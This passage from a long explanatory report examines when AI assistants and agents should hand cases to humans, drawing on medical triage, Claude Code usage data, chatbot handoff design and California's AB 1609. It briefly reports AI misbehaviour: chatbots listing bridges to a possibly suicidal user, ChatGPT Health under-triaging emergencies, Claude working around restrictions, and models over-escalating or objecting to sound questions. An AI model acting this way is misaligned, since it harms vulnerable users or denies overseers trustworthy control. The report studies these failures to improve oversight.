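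To estimate how confident the models were in their own answers, the researchers removed the hints. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint that was 90% reliable, they inferred that it believed it was right 90% of the time. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The method is indirect, and several models did not escalate steadily less as the hints improved, so any single estimate is rough.

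A model's self-estimates can also be accurate on average but far off on particular kinds of case. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some toxic comments. Confidence also did not predict how readily a model escalated. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimates of its own accuracy, yet was among the models most likely to escalate. Anyone deploying a model therefore needs to measure both its escalation threshold and its calibration, preferably on their own kind of case.

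### What happens in everyday use

In both HiL-Bench and the tests of implicit thresholds, agents could ask for help without interrupting anyone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers people doing their own work with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

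Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), obtain passwords or other access (12%), and get approval (11%). Users interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections must have come when Claude should have asked, but the figures do not separate these from cases where Claude had no reason to think it was missing anything.

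By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can switch this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is one stretch of work from when Claude starts until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

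Other explanations are also plausible. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. Some may have tired of approving requests. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about Claude Code in August 2026, called this "confirmation fatigue" and argued that making people click "OK" every few steps does not produce safe behaviour. The approval figures would look the same whether users had stopped reading the requests or had learned when to trust the agent.

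Anthropic also cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it acts, may affect how often it stops. Usage records cannot show whether Claude stops at the right moments, because they include its stops but not a list of the moments when it should have stopped. Calculating recall requires such a list, which HiL-Bench has because it plants the gaps deliberately. If Claude guessed a date format and the user never noticed, the usage record would look the same as if there had been nothing to ask.

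Precision is easier to estimate than recall, since a company could ask users whether each question was worth the interruption. To estimate recall, it would have to randomly sample sessions in which Claude did not stop, have experts look for assumptions it should have checked, and trace the consequences. Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its researchers from reading the sessions, so they had Claude classify them.

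Interruptions are a poor substitute for that list of right moments because they depend on someone watching, and people may watch least when the work is hardest to follow. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures overestimates.

### Questions that somebody can answer

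HiL-Bench requires each gap to have a single exact answer, and reviewers rejected any that did not. This makes scoring reliable but excludes category breakdowns. Even the strangest gaps have a prepared answer. For example, one request combines "hydrocarbon" with metals, although hydrocarbons contain only hydrogen and carbon, and the simulated colleague still has an answer for how to proceed. An agent that objected to the whole task because no query would give the user what they needed would probably be told that its question was irrelevant.

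The white pill and the missing new address would make good HiL-Bench items, but the morphine message would fail the review. In HiL-Bench, an agent asks well by naming the information it lacks. No missing information would settle the morphine case, so the agent would have to describe the situation and let someone else decide what kind of task it is.

The usage data from Claude Code is similarly slanted towards stops that presuppose the task makes sense, such as those for choosing between approaches, obtaining a password or getting approval. The published reasons cover 92% of Claude's stops, and none is that the user asked for the wrong kind of thing. Such stops may be among the other 8%, or Claude may have classified them as "vague or incomplete requests" when it sorted the reasons.

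DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju came somewhat closer with additional cases in which a self-driving car is about to crash and the model must predict which of two groups a person would save. The six models they tested escalated between 68% and 100% of these dilemmas, and the hints made little difference. A high rate means little for models that escalate nearly everything. But Qwen3.5-9B, which acted readily on hotel bookings and loans, escalated about 70% of the dilemmas, so it was responding to something other than the stated odds. It may have recognised that the question has no agreed answer, as the researchers suggest, or it may only have reacted to the mention of deaths. Either way, both options were still the right kind of answer, and there is no time to wait for a person to choose one when a car is seconds from a collision.

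## How do medical triage protocols deal with cases that fit no rule?

Emergency departments constantly receive patients whose problem nobody has identified yet. Before anyone makes a diagnosis, a nurse sorts these patients by urgency, a process called triage. Diagnosis may take hours, but a nurse can usually judge within minutes how long a patient can safely wait and who should see them.

### Four questions instead of a list of complaints

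The Emergency Severity Index sorts patients into five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. The nurse works through four questions in order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention? If so, they are level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, is the patient newly confused or lethargic, or are they in severe pain or distress? If so, they are usually level 2.
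3. How many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, scans or a specialist's opinion, will staff need before they can decide where the patient goes next? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5.
4. Are the heart rate, breathing rate or oxygen level in a dangerous range? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

A nurse can answer all four questions without knowing the diagnosis or matching the patient to a listed complaint. If the pharmacy's customers went to an emergency department instead, the one who wants the white pill would be level 5, like the handbook's example of a patient who has lost an inhaler and only needs a new prescription. The customer who finished the box of sleeping tablets could be level 2, because swallowing a toxic dose is a high-risk event. The customer whose mother died could also be level 2, since the handbook's examples of severe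 psychological distress include an acute grief reaction. The nurse would not have to work out whether this customer wanted to cancel anything. Someone would still have to decide how to help her and what to do about the morphine, but she would be with people who could make those decisions.

The index also has a rule for missing information. If a patient is confused and nobody knows their history, the nurse should assume that the confusion is new and assign level 2. Because the levels are ordered by urgency, a nurse in doubt can choose the more urgent one. The pharmacy assistant cannot do this, because none of "refill", "cancel" and "explain" is a more cautious version of the others.

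The fourth question is meant to identify patients who look well but aren't. The handbook describes an alert elderly patient who complains of dizziness and turns out to have a heart rate of 32, which makes the patient level 1.

The Manchester Triage System, which many European hospitals use, starts from a list of about fifty charts, and the nurse chooses one according to the patient's main complaint. Some charts, such as "unwell adult" and "worried parent", are broad enough to serve as the list's "something else". The nurse doesn't need the probability that George Barnard found missing from "something else", because these charts are used to check for general signs of danger, such as heavy bleeding or reduced consciousness, which matter whatever the cause.

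Neither system makes triage easy. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the right index level 59% of the time, and another in which they answered the second question correctly about 43% of the time. In a study of abdominal pain, 52.1% of patients over 80 got too low a priority. Experienced nurses tended to underestimate urgency, while inexperienced nurses tended to overestimate it. Researchers also found that Black patients in the US veterans' health system got less urgent scores than white patients. Many of these errors can be corrected because the patient is still in the waiting room, and the nurse can change the level if the patient's condition changes.

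### Triage by telephone

Telephone triage is closer to the pharmacy assistant's position, because the call handler can't see the patient. England's NHS 111 line took an average of 53,000 calls a day in July 2026, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection (provisional)* (2026). The call handlers, most of whom are not clinicians, read out questions from a program called NHS Pathways, starting with threats to life and moving on to less serious possibilities. The answers lead not to a diagnosis but to a type of service and a time limit, such as an ambulance now or a family doctor within a day. In July, 11.5% of triaged calls ended in a referral to the ambulance service.

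The handler has to choose a main symptom from a list to reach the right questions, but a call may not fit any of them well. The handler can then bring in a nurse or paramedic who works for the service. Gaps in the list therefore don't pose much danger, as long as the handler notices the poor fit and a clinician is free.

There is little direct evidence on how often that works. Wilson (2026), in *Call Rates, Acuity and Outcomes Across Deprivation Quintiles*, analysed about 1.75 million calls from before and after Yorkshire's ambulance service switched its 999 calls to NHS Pathways during 2025. Outcomes were broadly similar under both systems, but the comparison is between different periods and doesn't isolate the calls that fitted badly. Between 13% and 15% of callers, depending on how deprived their area was, contacted the service again within 72 hours. Some had probably been given the wrong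 advice, and others had got worse or had a new problem, but either way the service had another chance to assess them correctly.

### Calling for help without naming a reason

Once patients are on a ward, staff track them with an early warning score, which adds up points for abnormal measurements such as a fast heart rate or a high temperature. A high total triggers a review. A patient can get worse before the score rises, so many hospitals also let a nurse call for help just because they are worried. Australian hospitals made worry a formal criterion in the 1990s, when they set up emergency teams that any member of staff could call to a ward. The nurse doesn't have to know what is wrong. An agent would be doing something similar if it reported, "None of my actions suits this message, and I can't say what would."

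It is less clear whether such teams save lives. MERIT, a trial in 23 Australian hospitals published in 2005, found that introducing them greatly increased emergency calls but did not clearly reduce cardiac arrests, unplanned admissions to intensive care or unexpected deaths. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show what the worry criterion contributed.

In England, patients and families can now escalate a case too. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* traces the policy to the death of Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who developed sepsis in hospital after injuring her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and she died in 2021. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if staff had moved her to intensive care earlier. Under Martha's Rule, anyone who thinks a patient is deteriorating and the ward team isn't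 responding can phone a dedicated number and get a rapid review from a different team.

NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives results for the 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026:

| Who called | Calls | Share that concerned acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Family or carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, and another 45% led to some other change in treatment. If deterioration is the only good reason to call, 32% of all calls were justified. But 37% of the remaining calls revealed a clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and another 37% revealed a failure of communication. When people can call without naming a reason, they raise problems the designers didn't anticipate, and it would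 be odd to count all of those calls as over-escalation.

The burden of Martha's Rule has been small so far. It led to 1,180 calls in March 2026, in a country with about 1.5 million hospital admissions a month. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts produced only 69 calls and needed no extra clinical staff. Low awareness may partly explain the low numbers. The Independent's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) reports that only about one person in three knew of the process.

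Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls, and in 81% of these cases the score would not have triggered a review. More than two thirds of those patients then got a transfer or a change in treatment, so acting on worry does find patients that the measurements miss. But these figures leave out most of the score's successes, because when a doctor comes because of a high score, the family has less reason to phone. The 81% is therefore not the share of all deteriorating patients that the score misses. There is also no comparison group to show which patients the ward team would have helped anyway. The NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha's Rule Summative Evaluation* is studying whether the rule reduces deterioration, which is still unknown.

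Staff are also supposed to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Where staff had asked this before a deterioration call, the patient's answer was the reason for the call in 24% of cases, and 80% of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Asking helps because frightened patients may not speak up unless asked. A pharmacy assistant could similarly ask, before it closes a conversation, whether it has dealt with the customer's concern.

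NHS England's core standards for Martha's Rule also require a clinician who isn't directly responsible for the patient's care to review the case, consider the patient's condition as a whole, and report back to whoever raised the concern. An independent reviewer helps because the ward team may have explained away the warning signs, as Gary Klein says people sometimes do to preserve their picture of a situation.

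### What to say when handing over

Someone who escalates a case has to explain it quickly to a person who knows nothing about it. Many hospitals use a format called SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The US Navy developed it for submarines, and the health-care company Kaiser Permanente adapted it for medicine. If the pharmacy assistant could send the morphine message to a pharmacist, an SBAR handover might read:

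- Situation: a customer wrote at 8:10 that her mother died last night and that her morphine is still in the fridge.
- Background: the mother's record shows a morphine prescription, last supplied nine days ago. The customer has not asked for anything.
- Assessment: refilling, cancelling or explaining the prescription would not deal with this. There is a strong opioid in the house. I don't know whether anyone is at risk.
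- Recommendation: please phone her this morning. I have changed nothing on the record.

The assessment doesn't have to contain a diagnosis. A widely used SBAR template for nurses includes wording for a caller who isn't sure what the problem is but can see the patient getting worse. It therefore suits cases that fit no category better than the reasons listed in the Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol do. The recommendation can also cover how quickly to act instead of which treatment to give, so the pharmacist doesn't start from the assistant's mistaken "cancel".

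In a 2018 review of research on SBAR, Müller and colleagues found moderate evidence that it improves patient safety, especially when used for telephone calls. The studies tested people who had already decided to call someone, so they don't show whether SBAR helps people recognise when they should call.

### Why trauma care tolerates one error more than the other

Over-triage means treating a patient as more urgent than they are, and under-triage means treating them as less urgent. They are the medical versions of over-escalation and under-escalation. Ambulance crews risk both when deciding whether to take an injured person to a major trauma centre or an ordinary hospital.

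Guidance from the American College of Surgeons has long set different targets for two kinds of triage error. As researchers usually apply them, no more than 5% of severely injured patients should end up somewhere other than a trauma centre, while 25% to 35% of patients with lesser injuries may go to one unnecessarily. A severely injured person at the wrong hospital may die for lack of a surgeon, whereas an unnecessary trip to a trauma centre uses money and staff time and can delay someone else's care.

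These limits allow a lot of false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 injured people are severely injured. Crews who just meet both limits take 95 of them to the trauma centre, along with 315 of the other 900. Recall is 95%, but precision is 23%. The trauma system accepts this low precision on purpose and staffs its centres for it. At its lower threshold, the pharmacy assistant had about the same precision but much lower recall, so the pharmacy would handle a similar share of false alarms and still miss a much larger share of the real cases.

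### ChatGPT Health as a triage nurse

Many people now ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested its advice soon afterwards in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine, and three physicians independently assigned each case to one of four levels: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency. The researchers then gave the chatbot 16 versions of each case, varying details such as the patient's race and gender and whether the message played down the symptoms, and collected 960 responses.

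The chatbot did well on the two middle levels and badly at both ends. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies, including some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and others whose breathing was about to fail. The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it also over-triaged 65% of non-urgent cases.

The chatbot seems to have been biased towards moderate advice. Random errors alone would not make the ends of the scale the hardest part, because errors there can only go towards the middle, since nothing is more urgent than an emergency. A reviewer in the journal's published peer review file called the pattern a central tendency bias and thought it probably reflected the model's training data. The same reviewer considered the study's design and analysis rigorous.

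ChatGPT recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The emergencies it missed seem more like the undramatic message about the finished box of sleeping tablets. Playing down the symptoms made matters worse, with an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift in the advice. If 5% of responses would otherwise have shifted towards less urgent care, an odds ratio of that size would raise the share to 38%. Under Martha's Rule, by contrast, a relative's worry can bring a hospital review, but a relative's reassurance doesn't cancel one triggered by the early warning score.

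Messages about crisis lines also appeared inconsistently when the patient had suicidal thoughts.

The 960 responses are variations on only 60 cases, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52%. People also find triage hard, as the nurses' 59% accuracy shows, although those studies used different patients and a different scale. The physician Sumant Ranji argues, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, that the real test will be how such systems perform in real-world triage, where he thinks clinicians currently do better. The study also tested a product as it was in early 2026. Every case had a correct level, so the study measured errors within a suitable set of categories. Those errors are still relevant to breakdown, because triage is supposed to work before anyone understands the case.

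### AI that leaves the decision to a clinician

Other medical systems are designed to hand over some or all of their cases. CoDoC, which Dvijotham and colleagues at Google published in 2023, learns when to rely on an existing diagnostic AI and when to rely on a clinician. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis, so nobody has to retrain the diagnostic AI. It uses these to find the ranges of scores in which the clinician is more likely to be right. On past mammograms from the UK, it would have reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without missing more cancers, compared with the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator.

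These results came from stored scans, not from a clinic where staff acted on CoDoC's decisions. As with other forms of learning to defer, a scan that shows something other than cancer still gets a cancer score. If that score falls in a range where the AI is usually right, no clinician sees the scan.

CoDoC also doesn't show the clinician why a case was deferred. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, tried to add an explanation. Their language model reads a medical report, estimates the probability of a disorder, and gives the best reason for and the best reason against it. The system defers the cases whose probability is closest to 50%. In a pilot, 20 researchers with biomedical training, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, judged the 30 most uncertain reports on spinal scans. They saw the model's reasoning only when they disagreed with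 it, and could then change their answer. Strong and colleagues report that the guidance was effective. But when a participant and the model made the same mistake, nothing prompted a second look. The deferral rule also would not have deferred the morphine message, since 94% is far from 50%.

*Towards Physician-Centered Oversight of Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Vedadi and colleagues at Google, 2025) tests a design that avoids that problem by handing over every case. The system, g-AMIE, questions the patient but may not give individual medical advice. It writes a summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a primary care physician edits or approves the plan before the patient sees anything. In a randomised test with 60 simulated consultations, evaluators rated its history-taking and summaries above those of nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who worked under the same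 restrictions. The comparison somewhat favours the machine, because clinicians don't normally take a history under such restrictions, and the patients were actors.

In such a system, the AI doesn't have to recognise that a case is strange, as long as its summary doesn't obscure the strangeness. A summary such as "Patient deceased, wishes to close prescription" would fail, because the physician might approve it in seconds. Including the patient's own words with the summary would reduce that risk. The drawback is that a physician has to look at everything, including the routine refills that the pharmacy bought its assistant to handle.

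### What an agent can borrow from triage

The easiest part of triage to copy is the order of the questions. Before choosing between "refill", "cancel" and "explain", the pharmacy assistant could ask whether anyone might come to harm in the next few hours and whether a pharmacist should see the message first. It could answer yes to the second question without knowing what the bereaved customer wants. The ChatGPT Health results show that a model can also misjudge urgency, so the pharmacy would need to test this step on undramatic messages as well as obvious emergencies.

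A counterpart to Martha's Rule, letting customers reach a pharmacist without first persuading the assistant that they need one, would also be simple to build. It would reveal some breakdowns that the assistant missed. A worry criterion for the assistant itself is less certain to work. Nurses' worry is informative because they have watched many patients get better or worse. When Wagner told small language models to look for false assumptions, they also objected to many sound questions.

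The pharmacy would have to supply several things that hospitals already have. A nurse who assigns level 2 alerts colleagues already at work in the treatment area, but a message the assistant marks urgent at two in the morning may sit in an inbox until nine. In that case the assistant would have to refer the customer to a service that is open, or tell her when someone will read her message.

The nurse is also trained to observe patients and has one in front of her. The Emergency Nurses Association intends its index for nurses with experience of both emergency care and triage, and warns that courses can't replace that experience. Such a nurse can see that a patient is pale, sweating or struggling to breathe. The assistant has one line of text from the customer who finished the sleeping tablets, and can't see how drowsy they are. It can ask, as a call handler would, but it depends on the customer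 being able and willing to answer.

Hospitals can also accept a rough first judgement because they can reassess a patient who stays in the waiting room or a caller who rings back. A customer who writes to the pharmacy about her mother's death and gets a cancellation notice may never write again. The pharmacy would therefore have to arrange its own reassessment, for example by having a pharmacist read, that same day, every conversation that mentions a death.

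## What do deployed assistants do when they reach their limits?

Companies that deploy assistants decide in advance what should trigger a handover to a person, and write those triggers into the software or the model's instructions. Most products combine several. The table applies six common triggers to the two pharmacy messages where a missed handover could do the most harm.

| Trigger | The dead mother's morphine | The finished box of sleeping tablets |
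|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | No | No |
| A listed keyword appears | Only if someone listed "died" or "morphine" | Only if someone listed "sleeping tablets" |
| The assistant fails repeatedly | No | No |
| A classifier detects a sensitive topic | Only if it covers bereavement | Perhaps, if it covers overdoses |
| The next action is forbidden or needs approval | Only if cancelling needs approval | Yes, if early refills need approval |
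| The model judges that it should hand over | Perhaps | Perhaps |

The simplest trigger for escalation is a customer asking for a person, and customers ask whether or not the software responds. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll of 1,001 American adults by Parloa, a company that sells AI customer service agents. More than half had tried to get around a chatbot, and 43.9% of those had yelled "human" or "person" down the phone. But the bereaved customer hasn't asked for anyone. She may not know that she is writing to a program with three actions, and she hasn't yet seen it fail.

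A keyword list that includes "died" would catch her message, but it would also catch "my phone died, please resend the code" and miss "we lost Mum on Tuesday". Adding "morphine" would send every routine morphine refill to a pharmacist. Counting failures doesn't help either, because the cancellation goes through at the first attempt.

An approval rule, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve the cancellation of any opioid prescription, would at least put the case in front of someone. But the pharmacist would see it as a yes-or-no question about a cancellation, and might well click "yes" because the patient is dead.

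The model's own judgement is the only one of the six that could respond to a situation nobody had listed. It is also the hardest to predict, because the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed widely in how readily they escalated.

### What a catch-all route would need

Many chatbots already have a way to handle messages that match nothing. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot Studio, a tool for building chatbots, describes a "fallback" topic that asks the customer to rephrase and, after two failed tries, passes the conversation to a person. But the fallback starts only when no other topic matches well enough, so it would not start for the morphine message, which matches "cancel" at 94%.

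To catch that message, the assistant would have to weigh handing over against the other actions every time, not just when they all score badly. It should also be able to give its reason for handing over in plain words, because a fixed list of reasons can be incomplete, just as a fixed list of actions can.

Many systems choose the queue for a handoff by topic, so a message the assistant wrongly labelled "cancel" would still go to whoever processes cancellations. A catch-all route needs someone whose job includes handling unsorted messages.

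### Customer service and the cost of a handoff

When a trigger fires in a typical customer service system, the bot stops replying, the software picks a queue, and the next free employee gets the transcript and any details the bot collected. Outside working hours, the bot may take a message or offer a callback. The outcome then depends on what the employee is allowed to do. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a representative who can take a complaint but can't reverse the charge or reach anyone who can.

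Businesses often judge a bot by containment, the share of conversations that never reach an employee. Brinsa points out that a customer who gives up after three irrelevant answers counts the same as one whose problem the bot solved.

A containment target rewards escalating too rarely. When the pharmacy's owner raised the threshold from 60% to 90%, the assistant missed fewer of the messages that needed a pharmacist, but it handed over 200 messages a day instead of 50, so containment fell from 95% to 80%. A manager with a containment target would be tempted to lower the threshold again.

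Pricing can add to the pressure. When the software company Intercom launched its bot Fin in 2023, it charged 99 cents for each conversation the bot resolved and counted a conversation as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help. On those terms, the pharmacy would have paid 99 cents for the morphine conversation if the customer had read the cancellation notice and closed the window.

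A single containment figure also doesn't show which problems the bot handles badly. Brinsa cites a 2023 survey of chatbot users by the research firm Gartner, which found a resolution rate of 58% for returns and cancellations but only 17% for billing disputes.

A better measure of success would include whether customers come back. Rules that New York City proposed in October 2026 would require businesses to count how many automated conversations ended in a resolution without a transfer, and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count would help identify some conversations that were wrongly counted as successes, but it would miss a bereaved customer who never writes again.

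### Crisis referrals in general chat assistants

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude usually have no staff to take over a conversation. When a user seems suicidal, they refer the user to outside help, which the user has to contact themselves. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI described training ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. It acknowledged that these safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

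*Protecting the well-being of our users* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an additional safeguard, in which a classifier scans conversations for signs of suicide risk. If it finds any, the app shows a banner with sources of help. Because the classifier doesn't write the reply, the banner can appear even when the reply doesn't address the risk.

Both companies reported improvement in 2025. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of its longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI found that an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies in difficult conversations from 77% to 91%. Each company designed its own test and decided what counted as a good reply, so their figures aren't comparable.

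Outside researchers have found that recognising the risk is often the hard part. McBain and colleagues (2025), at the research institute RAND, asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians rated how risky each was to answer. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions with the highest risk rating, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on those with intermediate ratings.

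Moore and colleagues (2025) tested models with a less explicit message, in which the writer has just lost a job and asks about tall bridges in New York. Some models expressed sympathy and listed bridges. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health showed crisis messages more often when patients described no specific method of suicide than when they described one, the opposite of what should happen. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

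Like the question about bridges, the message about the finished box of sleeping tablets combines an ordinary request with a fact the writer mentions in passing, and the danger lies in the combination. A classifier that looks for statements of intent could miss it. The morphine message poses the opposite risk. If the classifier mistook grief for suicidal thoughts, the customer would get a helpline number, which might be some comfort, but nobody would collect the morphine.

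### Questions and permission prompts

Agents that write code or operate a browser usually work for someone they can reach, and their developers have built ways for them to interrupt that person, just as robotaxi companies have built ways for their cars to contact remote staff. Claude Code has a tool that lets Claude ask the user a question and suggest a few answers. The interface adds an "other" option so the user can type a different one. When Claude Code asks for permission to act, the user can also refuse and explain what to do instead.

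According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the company's first browser agent asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order or sending an email. It gave the user control of the browser to enter passwords and payment details, and it declined some tasks, such as bank transfers. On particularly sensitive sites, it required the user to watch it work.

The type of action triggers a permission prompt, so the prompt appears even when the model has not detected a problem. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a suitable cancellation from an unsuitable one. A question tool can handle anything the model can describe, but only if the model recognises that it should ask, and agents in HiL-Bench often failed to recognise this.

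The option to type a reply is valuable in a category breakdown because it lets the person correct the assistant's picture of the case as well as its choice. Suppose the assistant asks a pharmacist, "Cancel the morphine now or at the end of the month?" The pharmacist can type, "Neither, I'll phone her." However, a pharmacist who sees the two options but not the customer's message has no reason to give that answer.

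### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish general accounts of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. Anthropic calls its account a constitution and published the current version in January 2026.

In 2025, the Model Spec took a fairly procedural approach to pausing. An agent was to work within an agreed "scope of autonomy", which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause, and when it must stop for clarification or approval. When deciding whether to ask a question, the agent was to weigh how bad a wrong assumption would be against how disruptive the interruption would be, much as in the threshold formula.

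OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value, but that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The morphine message is one such situation, because the pharmacy's owner told the assistant to choose among three actions but would almost certainly want something else here.

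Anthropic's constitution is more explicit that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task. It says Claude should look for ways to pose a question and keep working meanwhile, or to make its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, because that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the delay. It also prefers Claude to raise concerns before starting a task, since a half-finished job can do more harm than one never started.

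The constitution allows Claude to report that it can't see a way to do a task as specified, and treats this as much better than getting around a safeguard. Such a report would be a good response to the morphine message, provided Claude recognised that none of its tools suited the message. The advice about destructive actions might not apply, because a cancellation looks harmless and easy to reverse.

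The constitution also sets some minimum protections that a business can't switch off. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, "even if not why", so that they can look elsewhere, and it should point them to emergency services when life is at risk. The bereaved customer would get a referral at best. Providing a pharmacist to take over is up to the business that deploys the model. Both companies' documents describe intended behaviour, and models sometimes depart from it, as Anthropic's disclosures about Claude working around restrictions showed.

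### California's right to reach a person

California has made some of these handovers a legal duty. CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) gives the text of the act, which became law on 28 September 2026. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The act covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. Its duty to provide a person applies whether or not they use chatbots. During business hours, they must let customers ask for a person through ordinary commands, menus or spoken requests. They must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. After the connection, no wait should exceed 15 minutes, and all waits together should not exceed an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply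 to requests by email, web form or voicemail.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of the June draft, lists a callback appointment "within one hour" in its opening summary but within one business day in its detailed account. The enacted text gives most businesses one business day. Businesses under a state pharmacy regulation have a separate option, which is to return a phone call within one business hour.

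Violations carry penalties of up to $5,000 for the first and $10,000 for each one after. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and a business meets the good-faith standard if it uses commercially reasonable and practicable measures designed to achieve compliance. The exemptions include hospitals' communications about health care, credit reporting agencies, and telephone and water services that comply with certain state rules.

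The labour unions behind the bill argued that chatbots misunderstand complex needs and trap people in loops, and that being unable to reach a pharmacist could affect someone's health. The unions also had jobs to protect. Government Technology reports that the bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, expected the bill to benefit the workforce. The Senate committee cited a company's survey of 594 consumers, 81% of whom said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

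Businesses objected most strongly to the time limits. An early draft required a connection within five minutes, which the Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called too rigid. According to Government Technology, lobbyists at one point asked for up to an hour. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter for a business coalition, argued that even 15 minutes could push staff to put speed before care and make it harder to prioritise urgent cases.

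The concern about urgency is reasonable, since a triage nurse doesn't see patients in order of arrival, but the appointment option largely addresses it. A pharmacy chain could phone back later about a refund and use the time to handle a possible overdose, if it had a way to tell the two apart.

Other objections had mixed success. Internet Works, a trade group, complained that offering a chatbot could trigger costly duties even for free services, but the act's definition of services excludes those with a free option. The Business Software Alliance's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) opposed applying the bill to services that businesses sell to each other, and the act exempts communication channels intended solely for use between businesses.

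The Chamber also asked whether any live representative would count or only one qualified to solve the problem. The enacted text uses the term "customer service agent" and defines it broadly enough to include someone unqualified to answer a question about morphine.

### Who has to notice the failure

Under AB 1609, the customer has to notice that the assistant has failed and ask for someone else. The bereaved customer might take the cancellation notice as the pharmacy's complete answer. The customer who finished the sleeping tablets may get exactly what they asked for and have no complaint.

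The Chamber wanted the duties to apply only if the chatbot "is unable to address the customer's concerns". Legislators rightly left this condition out, because someone would have had to decide whether the chatbot was unable to help, and a business could have relied on the chatbot's own assessment. An early draft also required a complaints process for people who couldn't reach a human. That would have revealed some failures, but the final act doesn't include it.

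New York City's proposal puts more of the burden on the business. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that companies would have to disclose that a system is automated, let customers talk to a person, and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". By Brinsa's account, promising customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sending people to menus that don't address their problem, or giving them irrelevant answers, would also be a deceptive and unconscionable practice. A business could therefore break the rule even if the customer never asked for a person, although a single ill-judged cancellation notice probably wouldn't break it.

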